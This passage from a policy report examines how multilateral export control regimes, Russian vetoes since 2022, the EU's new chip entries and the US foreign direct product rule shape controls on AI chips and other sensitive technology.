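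After joining the NSG in 2004, China supplied Pakistan with four reactors without the group's agreement, although Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards. Two reactors at Chashma started up in 2016 and 2017, and two larger ones near Karachi followed in 2021 and 2022. China said that an agreement older than its membership covered the sales, which the United States disputed. The NSG's exemption for India did not start China's sales to Pakistan, because China had been building at Chashma since the 1990s. Russia had also supplied India without the safeguards that the guidelines required, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

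These sales were public, and the IAEA inspects the Chinese-built reactors, so better detection would have changed nothing. Any collective response by the other members would have needed China's consent.

Profit may not have been the main motive either. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, used a new data set to compare possible reasons for sensitive nuclear transfers. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and the data did not support economic explanations. Safeguarded power reactors are less sensitive than the transfers he studied, but the finding shows a weakness in the illustration above, which assumes that the sale harms both suppliers equally. China shares Pakistan's rivalry with India and may see a stronger Pakistan as an advantage. If the harm to a supplier's security is 0 instead of 8, selling alone brings it 10, and a penalty of 3 will not stop the sale.

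### Delay, cost and prevention

Whether these cases count as failures depends on whether export controls are supposed to prevent a weapons programme, delay it or make it more expensive. Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, does not expect controls to stop a determined state with even modest industrial capabilities, but argues that they can expose its purchases, raise its costs and give other governments time to use persuasion, sanctions or interdiction. Even a state that already has the weapons may need longer to develop the next generation.

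His own institute had earlier taken a harsher view. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* says that diverted foreign supplies were prominent in the known cases of nuclear proliferation, and it calls all of those cases export control failures. That judgment is fair if the controls are meant to prevent proliferation, but the known cases exclude any state that gave up, or never started, because the equipment was too hard to get.

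Measuring how much controls delay a buyer or raise its costs requires an estimate of when it would have got the item without them, and at what price. A rough estimate is possible for the propeller machines. The Soviet trade organisation made its first approach early in 1980 and had two machines installed by December 1983. This took less than four years, some of which would have been needed anyway to negotiate, build and ship machines weighing 220 tonnes each. The first four cost $17.4 million, or $4.35 million each, and Wrubel values that model at $4–5 million. On these figures, apart from finder's fees, the Soviet Union paid little or no premium for breaking the embargo.

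Libya is a better case for delay, because it was still assembling equipment when the ship was stopped, and other governments used the time to negotiate an end to its program. Delay should also matter more for goods that become outdated quickly. A propeller mill remains useful for decades, whereas an AI chip that arrives four years late has to compete with newer generations.

### Do members export differently?

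A good test of the regimes would compare similar suppliers inside and outside them, before and after the insiders joined, but most of the available studies don't make this comparison. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to restrict supply, but it doesn't show whether the regimes do so. Suppliers may also have chosen to help states that were already determined to build a bomb, which would make their help seem to matter more than it did.

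In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann found in a statistical analysis that non-proliferation norms had little effect on civilian nuclear cooperation. This is only weak evidence that the NSG fails to stop the sales it is meant to stop, because it allows most civilian cooperation under safeguards.

The University of Georgia Center for International Trade and Security (2002) evaluated all four regimes and described growing political and economic pressures that limited their ability to stem the spread of weapons. According to Brockmann, US congressional auditors found in the same year that many NSG members were not sharing even basic information, and that some reported export refusals late or not at all. Secure electronic systems have since fixed part of this problem. Both assessments examined how the regimes operated and did not estimate what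 members would have exported without them.

The comparison is harder because states that join may already have been restrained, or may have nothing to sell. A 2004 article, *Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?*, used the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime as case studies and found that many members had neither relevant programmes nor the ability to export.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regime has 40 members, of which only 15 make sensitive goods, and that 3 of those 15 make a reckless sale. Outside the regime, 10 states make such goods, and 2 of them make a reckless sale. Among states that make the goods, the rate is 20 per cent both inside and outside the regime. Counting all 40 members lowers the inside rate to 7.5 per cent, which makes the regime look very effective.

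Comparing a country's policy before and after it joins would avoid this error but introduce another, because governments sometimes change their policy to get in. Ford reports that Russia overcame American reluctance to admit it to Wassenaar by agreeing not to sell plutonium reprocessing equipment to Iran. A study that looked for changes only after Russia joined would miss that promise, which may be one of the larger effects of membership.

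Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, draws on newly released archives to argue that the NSG was incomplete in the 1970s and began to function properly only in the 1990s. If so, a comparison that starts in 1975 would mix the two periods. The evidence that membership itself changes exports is therefore thin, and none of these studies reliably estimates how many years controls have added to a weapons programme.

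### What rivals will refuse together

Defenders of the regimes point to benefits that a count of sales does not measure. Licensing lets a government see where sensitive goods are going, even if it approves every application. Brockmann also credits the regimes with setting norms for non-members that copy their control lists. Members exchange intelligence about buyers and their methods, although they often share the most sensitive material only with close partners.

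The strongest evidence for a shared norm comes from the Cold War. The Carnegie Endowment's 2017 study found that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated without interruption in running the NSG. Ford's explanation is that neither superpower wanted more states to have nuclear weapons. He believes enough of this shared interest in preventing their spread survives, for chemical and biological weapons as well, to make the control regimes worth supporting.

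He is much more critical of Wassenaar and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which he considers poorly suited to competition between great powers. Macartney goes further in *Evolving Threats, Un-evolving Solutions* (2023), arguing that open, non-discriminatory regimes gave Russia and China access to Western technology without making them behave as their partners had hoped. She wants to bring back parts of CoCom, though she concedes that it was informal and lacked enforcement. The propeller case supports her concession, since companies in member states supplied the Soviet navy even though CoCom had a named adversary and a veto over sensitive sales.

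Ford's distinction matters for frontier AI because chip controls can serve different aims. If the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorist groups, a careless sale might hurt both rival powers, as with nuclear weapons. If the aim is to hold back China's military and AI industry, China has no reason to refuse any sale, and the agreement would have to work among suppliers who accept that aim and are willing to give up the sales.

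## What did Russia's invasion of Ukraine change?

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, these groups still needed both countries' consent for every decision. Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, so that group's record since 2022 gives a rough idea of how the others might have fared without Russia. The comparison is imperfect because the Australia Group also lacks China and deals only with chemical and biological weapons.

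### Chairs and public statements

Russia held the MTCR's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. Brockmann recounts that most other members, including the heads of the regime's expert groups, stopped working with the Russian chair. Russian officials kept making outreach visits in the regime's name, largely without those members. They visited Belarus on 2–3 March 2022, a week after the invasion began, and later the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan.

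Every member still attended the MTCR's October 2022 plenary in Montreux, where Switzerland took over the chair. The members made a few editorial changes to the control list but could not agree on a public statement, so the Swiss chair published its own report. In 2023 they again failed to agree on a statement. By then they were also disputing who should hold the chair. Many states volunteered, but Brockmann and Héau found that Russia seemed willing to accept very few of them, and Brazil ended up chairing the MTCR and the NSG at the same time. The MTCR held no plenary in 2025 because of a dispute over the chair, according to a July 2026 report by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

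The NSG has kept meeting, but its members could not agree on a public statement in 2022, in 2023 or at their July 2025 plenary in Cape Town. They also deadlocked over who should chair the group in 2026 and eventually confirmed Argentina, the chair in 2022–23, until the end of the year.

When a regime publishes no statement after a plenary, the format is partly the reason. All members must agree to the plenary statements of the NSG and the MTCR, whereas Wassenaar's chair issues a summary that does not need consensus. Wassenaar has therefore published an account of every plenary since 2022, although its members are just as divided over the war. NSG members can still agree on a text if it is factual enough. In April 2026, for example, they sent the IAEA an updated history of the group for publication.

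A dispute over the chair does more damage, since it can prevent a plenary. It may also affect what the group discusses. When Brazil chaired the MTCR, it promised to balance control of missile technology against states' right to obtain it for legitimate purposes. Brazil might have said this anyway, but if Russia can rule out most Western candidates, chairs will express such views more often.

Wassenaar has had less trouble than the MTCR in filling its chair. Italy, Japan and South Korea, all of which have sanctioned Russia, became chair in 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. There is no public explanation of why Russia accepted them when the MTCR could not agree on a chair.

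### The Australia Group without Russia

Members of the Australia Group strongly condemned Russia's actions at their 2022 plenary. In a statement from Paris in June 2026, they deplored the use of riot control agents as a weapon against Ukraine, which Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors had confirmed in three reports (Australia Group, 2026). They also asked all countries to control exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent allegedly used against Ukraine. Russia could have blocked such a statement in any of the other three regimes.

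In 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would apply the group's rules without being members. Until then, Kazakhstan had been the only such adherent.

The Australia Group's control lists, however, have not changed much faster than those of the other regimes. In 2022 the members added four marine toxins and removed cholera toxin, and in 2023 they added dipropylamine and clarified an entry for gas monitors. Revising a technical list takes time even among governments that get along. The group also has a permanent Australian chair, so there is no yearly appointment for a member to block, an advantage unrelated to Russia.

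Some problems in the other regimes are older than the war. None of the four regimes has admitted a new member since 2018. Nine EU countries are waiting to join the MTCR, and the EEAS calls the obstruction of their applications "longstanding".

### What Russia blocked at Wassenaar

Wassenaar's members keep their deliberations confidential, so there is no public record of who objected to what. The evidence for Russian vetoes comes from officials and researchers, and it is stronger for some technologies than for others.

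Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly" blocked American proposals on quantum technology. Their source is a public talk by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, the US export control office. He was in a position to know, but he also represented the government whose proposals had failed.

In March 2023 the Netherlands announced national controls on advanced chipmaking machines and said it would propose similar ones at Wassenaar. The Dutch trade minister thought consensus unlikely and warned that Russia might block the proposal. This was a forecast, so it doesn't establish that Russia later did so.

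The evidence that Russia blocked controls on advanced computing chips is indirect. The EEAS says that several EU governments adopted national controls on emerging technologies "blocked in the international regimes", and that the European Commission added these controls to the EU's common list in September 2025. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) lists quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance among the additions. Chips of the kind used for frontier AI were therefore probably among the items blocked at Wassenaar. But the EEAS does not say which country blocked them, and the Commission's white paper of January 2024 referred only to "reports" of Russian blocking.

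SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on 2025, makes the plainest statement, attributing Wassenaar's failure to agree on several additions to "a Russian veto". SIPRI's researchers follow the regimes closely and have spoken at their meetings, so their judgement is well informed, but it is still an outside account of a closed discussion. Together, the sources make it very likely that Russia vetoed several new entries, but they are weaker evidence that it blocked controls on any particular chip or machine.

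Some of these entries might have been delayed even without Russia's objections. In 2022 Wassenaar's members were discussing controls on quantum technology, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), the interception of communications and the jamming of drones. Brockmann expected agreement to take more time regardless of the war, because it is hard to define a fast-moving technology in terms that will not soon be out of date. However, EU governments, which account for 26 of Wassenaar's 42 members, later accepted many of the blocked controls. It is unknown how other members such as India, Turkey or South Africa would have responded if Russia had stayed silent.

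### What the members still agreed on

Wassenaar's members submitted 105 proposals to change the lists in 2022. They agreed on new entries for certain submarine motors and supersonic flight technology, and updated the controls on high-performance computers. In 2023 they added equipment used to make certain electronic components.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing metal powders used in additive manufacturing. Additive manufacturing had been a difficult subject in discussions two years earlier, so Russia was not blocking every new control on emerging technology.

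The changes of December 2025 were more modest. Members revised entries for lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and raised the energy density at which rechargeable batteries need a licence, which frees some batteries from control. The Wassenaar Arrangement chair's summary for that year lists updates, clarifications and deletions but, unlike the 2024 summary, mentions no new controls. One year is too short to establish a trend, and an update can widen an entry as well as narrow it. Still, members can reach consensus more easily on removing an obsolete control, which helps every member's exporters, than on adding one that may hurt a member's own buyers.

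NSG members have also kept their lists current. In 2022 they aligned the entry for machines that shape centrifuge rotors with the dimensions of the controlled centrifuges. A year later they added equipment for new ways of producing heavy water, which some reactors use. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, says that in 2024 members endorsed a five-year review of their rules on enrichment technology, which found no need for changes. At the same conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) highlighted only one change from 2025. Members had changed the temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine, to match how the machines operate.

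Wassenaar has also continued to brief non-members. It held a technical briefing for nearly 20 of them in 2023, the first since 2018, and another in 2025. Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, said in *General Debate Statement* that it holds regular discussions with 45 countries.

| | **Australia Group** | **Nuclear Suppliers Group** | **Wassenaar Arrangement** | **Missile Technology Control Regime** |
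|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia a member?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **2025 plenary** | Sydney, July | Cape Town, July | Vienna, December | None |
| **Public statement for 2025** | Chair's statement | None agreed | Chair's statement | None |
| **Position in 2026** | Met in Paris in June and updated its lists | Argentina in the chair until the end of the year | South Korea in the chair; plenary due in December | No plenary publicly reported |

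Wassenaar's members were due to mark its thirtieth anniversary at their December 2026 plenary in Vienna. As of 4 December 2026, no outcome appeared to be public from that plenary or from any Nuclear Suppliers Group plenary under Argentina's current chairmanship. In June, the group's chair had promised only "More information soon" on the *Chair's Corner*, a web page for reporting to the public.

Since 2022, members of the NSG and Wassenaar have changed their control lists after every plenary, so "paralysis" is too strong a word. The NSG came much closer to it in its inactive years between 1978 and 1991.

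The word fits the MTCR better, at least for 2025, when it held no plenary and so had no chance to make decisions there. The other three regimes did make decisions that year, and the European Commission drew on them when it updated the EU's control list in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*.

The yearly updates, on items such as lasers and batteries, do little for a government that wants common controls on AI chips. Wassenaar is the regime that would list such chips, but advanced computing, the technology that matters most to some of its members, is one of the areas in which they have failed to agree.

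### The coalition outside the regimes

The regimes were not designed to restrict exports to one of their own members. Wassenaar's members report sales and refusals only for destinations outside the arrangement, and Russia is a member. If Norway refused to sell a laser to a company in Moscow, for example, Wassenaar's rules would not require Norway to tell Japan. Russia would also have had to consent to any collective decision aimed at it.

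Governments that wanted to cut off Russia's military industry therefore acted outside the regimes. In 2022 the EU, the United States and 10 other like-minded states (38 countries, counting EU members separately) adopted a common set of trade restrictions on Russia and Belarus. The group is now called the Global Export Control Coalition. In *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, SIPRI's yearbook chapter on 2022, Bromley, Maletta and colleagues describe the restrictions as the most wide-ranging on any major industrialized state since the Cold War.

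The coalition's members enforce the restrictions through their own export control systems, as regime members do, and the United States also extended its foreign direct product rule to cover Russia. Although the coalition could not have formed inside the old regimes, its members based their lists of restricted goods partly on the regimes' control lists, so companies and licensing officers already knew many of the entries. Russia had agreed to the ones from Wassenaar.

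Bromley and colleagues found that the restrictions clearly disrupted the flow of parts and components to Russia's defence industry, but they also saw signs that Russia was still obtaining many of these items from countries outside the coalition. Such diversion is hard to prevent when the intermediary country has not adopted the controls and its government sees no reason to stop the sale.

This evidence shows that the supply of military components to Russia fell and that some of it moved to other routes. It covers only the first year of the war and all military components, not just chips, so it cannot show how much of Russia's chip supply later recovered.

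Trade figures could help measure the effect of the controls, but spending can hide a fall in quantity because smuggled goods usually cost more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia used to import 100 chips at $1 each and now gets 50 through middlemen at $1.60 each. Its spending has fallen by only 20 per cent, from $100 to $80, but it gets half as many chips. Customs records may also miss some shipments, which would make the controls look more effective than they are. A good estimate would have to track quantities and types of chip as well as their value, and include exports from countries outside the coalition.

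SIPRI reports that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because American policy changed, while the EU expanded its embargo and tried to prevent evasion. Arms embargoes are only part of the restrictions, and this divergence does not prove that chip controls diverged too. But it does show a weakness in the coalition. Its members could act quickly in 2022 because they did not need Russia's consent, but they had no way to hold the United States to a common policy three years later.

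## How do like-minded states now agree controls without Russia?

The usual method is called "Wassenaar minus one". Governments discuss a possible control in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where all 42 members must agree. If they cannot all agree, the governments that wanted the control each add a nearly identical one to their own law. Russia can still veto changes to the Wassenaar list, but it cannot block national regulations in countries such as the Netherlands or Japan.

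The debate over this method began in earnest in January 2024, when American and EU officials discussed whether to remove Russia from Wassenaar or carry on without it. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that removal was hardly possible because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member and Russia would have had a vote on its own expulsion. A new regime was also unattractive because many countries' laws depend on the Wassenaar list and European governments were wary of controls that explicitly targeted China.

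### The national lists of 2023 and 2024

The Netherlands and Japan listed chipmaking equipment in 2023, after talks with the United States, and other countries followed. On 2 February 2024 France imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors, according to CSIS's timeline. Britain added the same two fields and additive manufacturing on 11 March. Canada acted on 19 June and Italy on 1 July, and Spain tightened its rules on 1 August. The United States published its rule on 6 September. The Netherlands expanded its controls on 7 September and Japan on 8 September.

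Three governments acted within three days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The subjects of their controls also match those Wassenaar's members were discussing in 2022, such as quantum technology and additive manufacturing. Norway, which introduced its controls in October 2024, said they would work only if as many countries as possible did the same, since buyers could otherwise go elsewhere.

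### Which allies can list items alone?

A government can use this method only if its own law lets it control an item that no regime has listed. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* examined the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It found that American allies can generally list advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on their own. Japan relied on a foreign trade law first passed in 1949. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights.

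The EU had no such power, so a Dutch control did not automatically apply in Belgium. Because goods move freely inside the single market, a Dutch company could sell a machine on the Dutch national list to a dealer in Antwerp, who could then ship it out of the EU without a licence. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, used this problem to argue for a single EU list.

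Article 10 of the regulation offers a partial remedy. The Commission compiles and publishes the national lists, most recently in July 2026, and other member states may then require a licence for items on them (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Belgium could therefore stop the machine, but only if its officials knew about the shipment and chose to use this power.

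Allied governments have fewer legal tools to back up a control list than the United States does. None has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to foreign-made goods. The EU has no counterpart to America's Entity List of restricted buyers and must use sanctions instead. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, but on narrower grounds.

Companies can easily get around a control that covers only exports if they can make the goods abroad. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and certain other chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal and largely defeated the purpose of the control.

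The Netherlands and Japan based their 2023 controls on existing laws, so legal powers alone do not explain why allies acted later than the United States. CSIS also points to allies' willingness to act and their capacity to enforce the rules.

### The American exception for equivalent controls

The US rule of 6 September 2024 brought these parallel national lists closer to being a system. It added 18 entries to the American control list, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* (2024), and required a licence to export the items anywhere in the world. It also created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries that had adopted equivalent technical controls.

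Eligibility depends on the item as well as the country. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists the countries that qualify for each entry. In the version of 5 September 2024, only Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for entry 2B910, in the materials-processing category. Canada and France qualified for all of entry 3A901, in the electronics category, but Australia qualified for only one part of it.

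An American firm could therefore ship a 2B910 item to Italy without applying for a licence. It had to apply to ship the same item to Germany, although BIS would normally approve. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* describes a presumption of approval for Country Group A:1, which consists of most Wassenaar members but not Russia. China and Russia face a presumption of denial, and BIS reviews applications for other destinations case by case. If Germany adopted an equivalent control, BIS could add Germany to the table.

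The benefit of doing so is modest. A close ally would probably have received the item anyway, so the exception mainly saves its companies paperwork and waiting time. It matters more for firms that send parts between several allied countries, because it also covers re-exports among eligible countries.

CSIS counted eleven partner countries that had introduced or announced such controls, nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. BIS's table also includes Canada. Changes to the table need a further legal step. BIS posted an updated version on 5 September 2024 and then issued *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a rule that took effect on 16 October.

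The September 2024 rule covered quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, additive manufacturing and technology for gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced chips use. AI chips stayed under a separate American entry, 3A090. The closest thing to a shared allied control on AI chips came from the EU.

### How the EU changed its common list

The European Commission updates the EU's common list, Annex I, by delegated act. This is a regulation that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months. Amendments must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under the international regimes or treaties, so in practice a veto in Wassenaar used to keep an item off the EU list as well.

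In a white paper dated 24 January 2024, the Commission proposed getting round this by using delegated acts to add blocked items once the member states had confirmed that they were committed to controlling them. The Council discussed the idea in May 2024 and called for further analysis.

According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted "further commitments in order to control additional items", also as members of Wassenaar. The legal argument depends on this phrase because the Commission needs a commitment by EU governments. On this reading, Russia and other non-EU members of Wassenaar do not have to share the commitment. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that some of the new controls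 did not have unanimous support in the regimes.

The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September 2025, and it came into force on 15 November. It put the blocked items in a new range of codes, the 500 series. In an EU code such as 3A501, the first digit gives the category (3 is electronics) and the hundreds digit shows where the control comes from. A 1 stands for the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, and a 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 5 tells an exporter that no regime has agreed the entry. The series began with items such as quantum computers, the extremely cold refrigerators they need, and high-performance chips.

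In a second round, the member states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026, and the Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 14 September. The regulation has been in force since 20 November. National Law Review (2026) reports that the new EU-only entries mainly cover data-centre chips and equipment for making semiconductors, plus a few unrelated items such as machines that print explosive devices.

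Several equipment entries on the EU's 2026 list closely resemble American controls that BIS revised in October 2023. Both cover tools that coat, bake or develop the light-sensitive layer used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, tools that inspect the masks, and tools that clean wafers. BIS made its revisions in anticipation of eventual multilateral control, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing, Supercomputing* (2023). The EU's 2026 update also dropped its general control on quantum computer technology, but kept quantum computers themselves and the technology for some of their components on the list.

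The Commission's power to adopt such updates originally ran for five years from 9 September 2021. In July 2026 the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for a tacit extension of another five years. The Commission adopted the 2026 update five days after the original period ended.

### Which chips are covered?

The EU's chip entry, 3A501.a.16, uses the same measure as the American one, total processing performance (TPP). The 2025 version covers any chip with a TPP of at least 6,000, including Nvidia's H100, which has a TPP of 15,832.

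The Commission's example of how a chip can reach the threshold of 6,000 contains an arithmetic error. It gives 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is right, because 750 × 8 = 6,000, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The 16-bit figure should have been 375 trillion. The American threshold is 4,800, so the drafters probably adapted an American text and forgot to change one of the numbers.

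The 2026 update added a band for chips designed for data centres that have a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 and a performance density of 5.92 or more. The EU calculates the density by dividing TPP by the area of only those logic circuits made with the three-dimensional transistors of modern processes.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 600 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 4,000 ÷ 600 = 6.67, so it has needed an EU export licence since 20 November 2026. With 800 square millimetres, its density would be 5.0 and the entry would not apply. The cutoff at this TPP is about 676 square millimetres.

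The table compares the two EU versions with the American thresholds in the February 2025 text. According to Holland & Knight, 3A090 was still the American entry for such chips after the rule of 19 November 2026. All the chips in the table are invented examples.

| **Example chip** | **Density** | **EU, November 2025** | **EU, November 2026** | **United States** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip, TPP 4,000, 600 mm² | 6.67 | Not listed | Listed | Listed (3A090.a) |
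| Data-centre chip, TPP 4,000, 800 mm² | 5.0 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed (3A090.b) |
| Data-centre chip, TPP 5,200, 1,000 mm² | 5.2 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed (3A090.a) |
| Gaming chip, TPP 5,200, 600 mm² | 8.67 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed (3A090.a) |

The 2026 update brought the EU closer to the United States but left two differences. The EU has no equivalent of 3A090.b, the American entry for chips of lower density. Between 4,800 and 6,000 TPP, the United States lists every chip, while the EU lists only dense ones made for data centres. A company building a large cluster from weaker chips would therefore find more of them unlisted in the EU than in the United States.

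The EU control is also broader because exporters need authorisation to send a listed chip to any country outside the EU, whereas American chip controls depend on the destination and on where the buyer has its headquarters. A general EU authorisation covers eligible shipments to a group of close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Faster than Wassenaar?

CSIS estimates that adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, even in favourable circumstances. After EU member states made their commitments, the new entries took less than six months to come into force in 2025 and about seven months in 2026.

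Avoiding Russia's veto did not by itself make the allies quick, and they look slower when the comparison starts from the American controls. The United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, but the EU's common list did not include them until November 2025. The American density test took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Mondaq, and the EU's version followed three years and three days later.

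Some of that time went into finding a legal route, which the EU will not have to do again. But this route also has a unanimity problem. In 2025 the Commission acted after all member states had accepted the commitments, so a single reluctant government could presumably have held up the list. The two-month objection period also gives buyers warning. The 2026 additions were public on 14 September, but the EU list did not require a licence to export the newly listed chips until 20 November. Chinese firms used a similar gap in 2023 to stockpile Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment.

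### Gaps and closed doors

Wassenaar controls reach beyond the 42 members because Taiwan, Singapore and Israel adopt similar ones. When an item is blocked, these three have no Wassenaar entry to copy, so they would have to wait or choose between several national versions with different thresholds. Norway copies the EU's common list into its own regulations, and is expected to do so with the latest update, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026). Other important suppliers may be harder to bring in. South Korea, which makes the high-bandwidth memory used alongside AI chips, does not appear in CSIS's timeline of new national controls up to October 2024.

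Differences between national rules also burden exporters, especially small ones, as the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU has complained. Industry groups disagree about the remedy. The German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish trade associations preferred a separate EU regime.

A shared entry also lacks some of the support a regime would provide. Wassenaar members must report when they approve a sale that another member refused, but this duty does not cover a chip that appears only on national lists. Governments may still tell each other about such sales.

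The resulting controls are easier to see than the negotiations behind them. Anyone can read the EU list, and BIS's table shows which countries the United States considered to have equivalent controls in September 2024. But the EU regulation of 2025 does not reproduce the members' commitments or name any outside state that made the same ones. Without a record of the talks, outsiders cannot tell who proposed the threshold of 6,000 or why the EU chose a higher figure than the United States. There is also no meeting where a country that considers the threshold unfair can object.

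### Is Wassenaar being hollowed out?

If states agree the most important new controls elsewhere, Wassenaar could end up only maintaining old entries. The EU's 2026 update, which combines decisions from the regimes with the EU's own additions, gives some support to this worry. Many of the regime decisions loosened controls, while almost all the EU-only changes tightened them. For example, the regimes raised the threshold for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, and the general power threshold for one common type of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts.

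The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, did agree a significant tightening when it extended its control on machines that assemble DNA and RNA to those that can build chains of more than 500 bases, down from 1,500. This fits the view that states agree new controls outside Wassenaar because Russia is a member, but a single year's changes are weak evidence. Any regime also has to raise obsolete thresholds at some point, whoever its members are.

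Agreeing controls without consensus could weaken Wassenaar even if Russia became more cooperative. Governments that know they can act this way have less reason to bargain with members such as India or Turkey, whose companies may one day supply the same goods. On the other hand, Russia gains less from a veto if the controls go ahead anyway. The allies could instead have waited for Russia to agree before adding the items to their lists. That would have preserved Wassenaar's authority, but the items would have gone uncontrolled in the meantime.

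So far the like-minded states have stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and still base their own control lists on its list. The controls they add depend on each government's willingness to match the others. CSIS warns that if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may go back to imposing its own rules on their companies.

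## Can American law that reaches abroad replace allied agreement?

The United States can sometimes control what an ally's companies sell without asking the ally. Its export regulations cover American goods wherever they are, and many goods that foreign companies make abroad. Two rules determine which foreign goods fall under US law. The de minimis rule is based on the value of the American parts inside a product. The foreign direct product rule, which the United States has expanded repeatedly since 2020, is based on the technology and equipment used to make the product.

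Both rules are in *Part 734* of BIS's regulations, which sets out what American export law covers. The discussion below uses the official text of 7 April 2026, except where the rule of 19 November 2026 changed the licence requirements for AI chips.

### Counting parts and tracing tools

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product generally stays outside US export controls if controlled American content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value. For a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 per cent. Certain items have no minimum, so a single American part can bring the whole product under the controls.

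The foreign direct product rule comes in several versions, but most of them ask the same questions:

1. Is the product of a kind that this version covers? Some versions cover only listed chips or tools, others almost anything.
2. Is it the direct product of listed American technology or software, or did it come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product?
3. Does the seller know that it is going to a covered country, company or use?

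If all three answers are yes, the product is subject to US law. The seller must then check whether the sale requires a licence, which depends on the item, destination and buyer.

The second requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because BIS (2022) confirmed that equipment used at any stage of production, including testing, counts as essential. One American testing machine can therefore bring a foreign factory's output within the rule.

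### One chip from Taiwan

Suppose a Taiwanese company designs an AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and a Taiwanese factory makes it using a listed American etching machine. The chip sells for $20,000 and contains $1,000 worth of controlled American parts. A customer in China orders one.

American content is 5 per cent of the price, so the de minimis rule doesn't apply. The American parts would have to be worth more than $5,000 to exceed the limit.

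The foreign direct product rule applies because the chip is powerful enough for entry 3A090.a on the American control list and was made using an American machine. The third question, about destination, hardly matters because the April 2026 text covers such chips wherever they are sent. The chip is therefore subject to US law, and selling it to the Chinese customer requires a licence.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the customer. Since 19 November 2026, a shipment to Malaysia has also needed one, unless the recipient belongs to an American-headquartered group and the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster. A shipment to Japan normally needs none, unless the exporter knows that the chip is for a data centre that rents too much computing power to Chinese companies. If BIS has neither approved nor authorized a chip's designer, the factory needs a licence to send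 the chip anywhere.

Suppose the same factory makes a simple chip for washing machines. The version of the rule for AI chips does not cover it, so a Chinese appliance maker can normally buy it. But if the buyer is Huawei, a different version makes even this chip subject to US law.

### From Huawei to chipmaking tools

BIS introduced that version in August 2020. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a page of official answers to exporters' questions, explains that the rule can cover a product made either with listed technology or in a plant that depends on it. The rule has no list of covered products because it targets a company.

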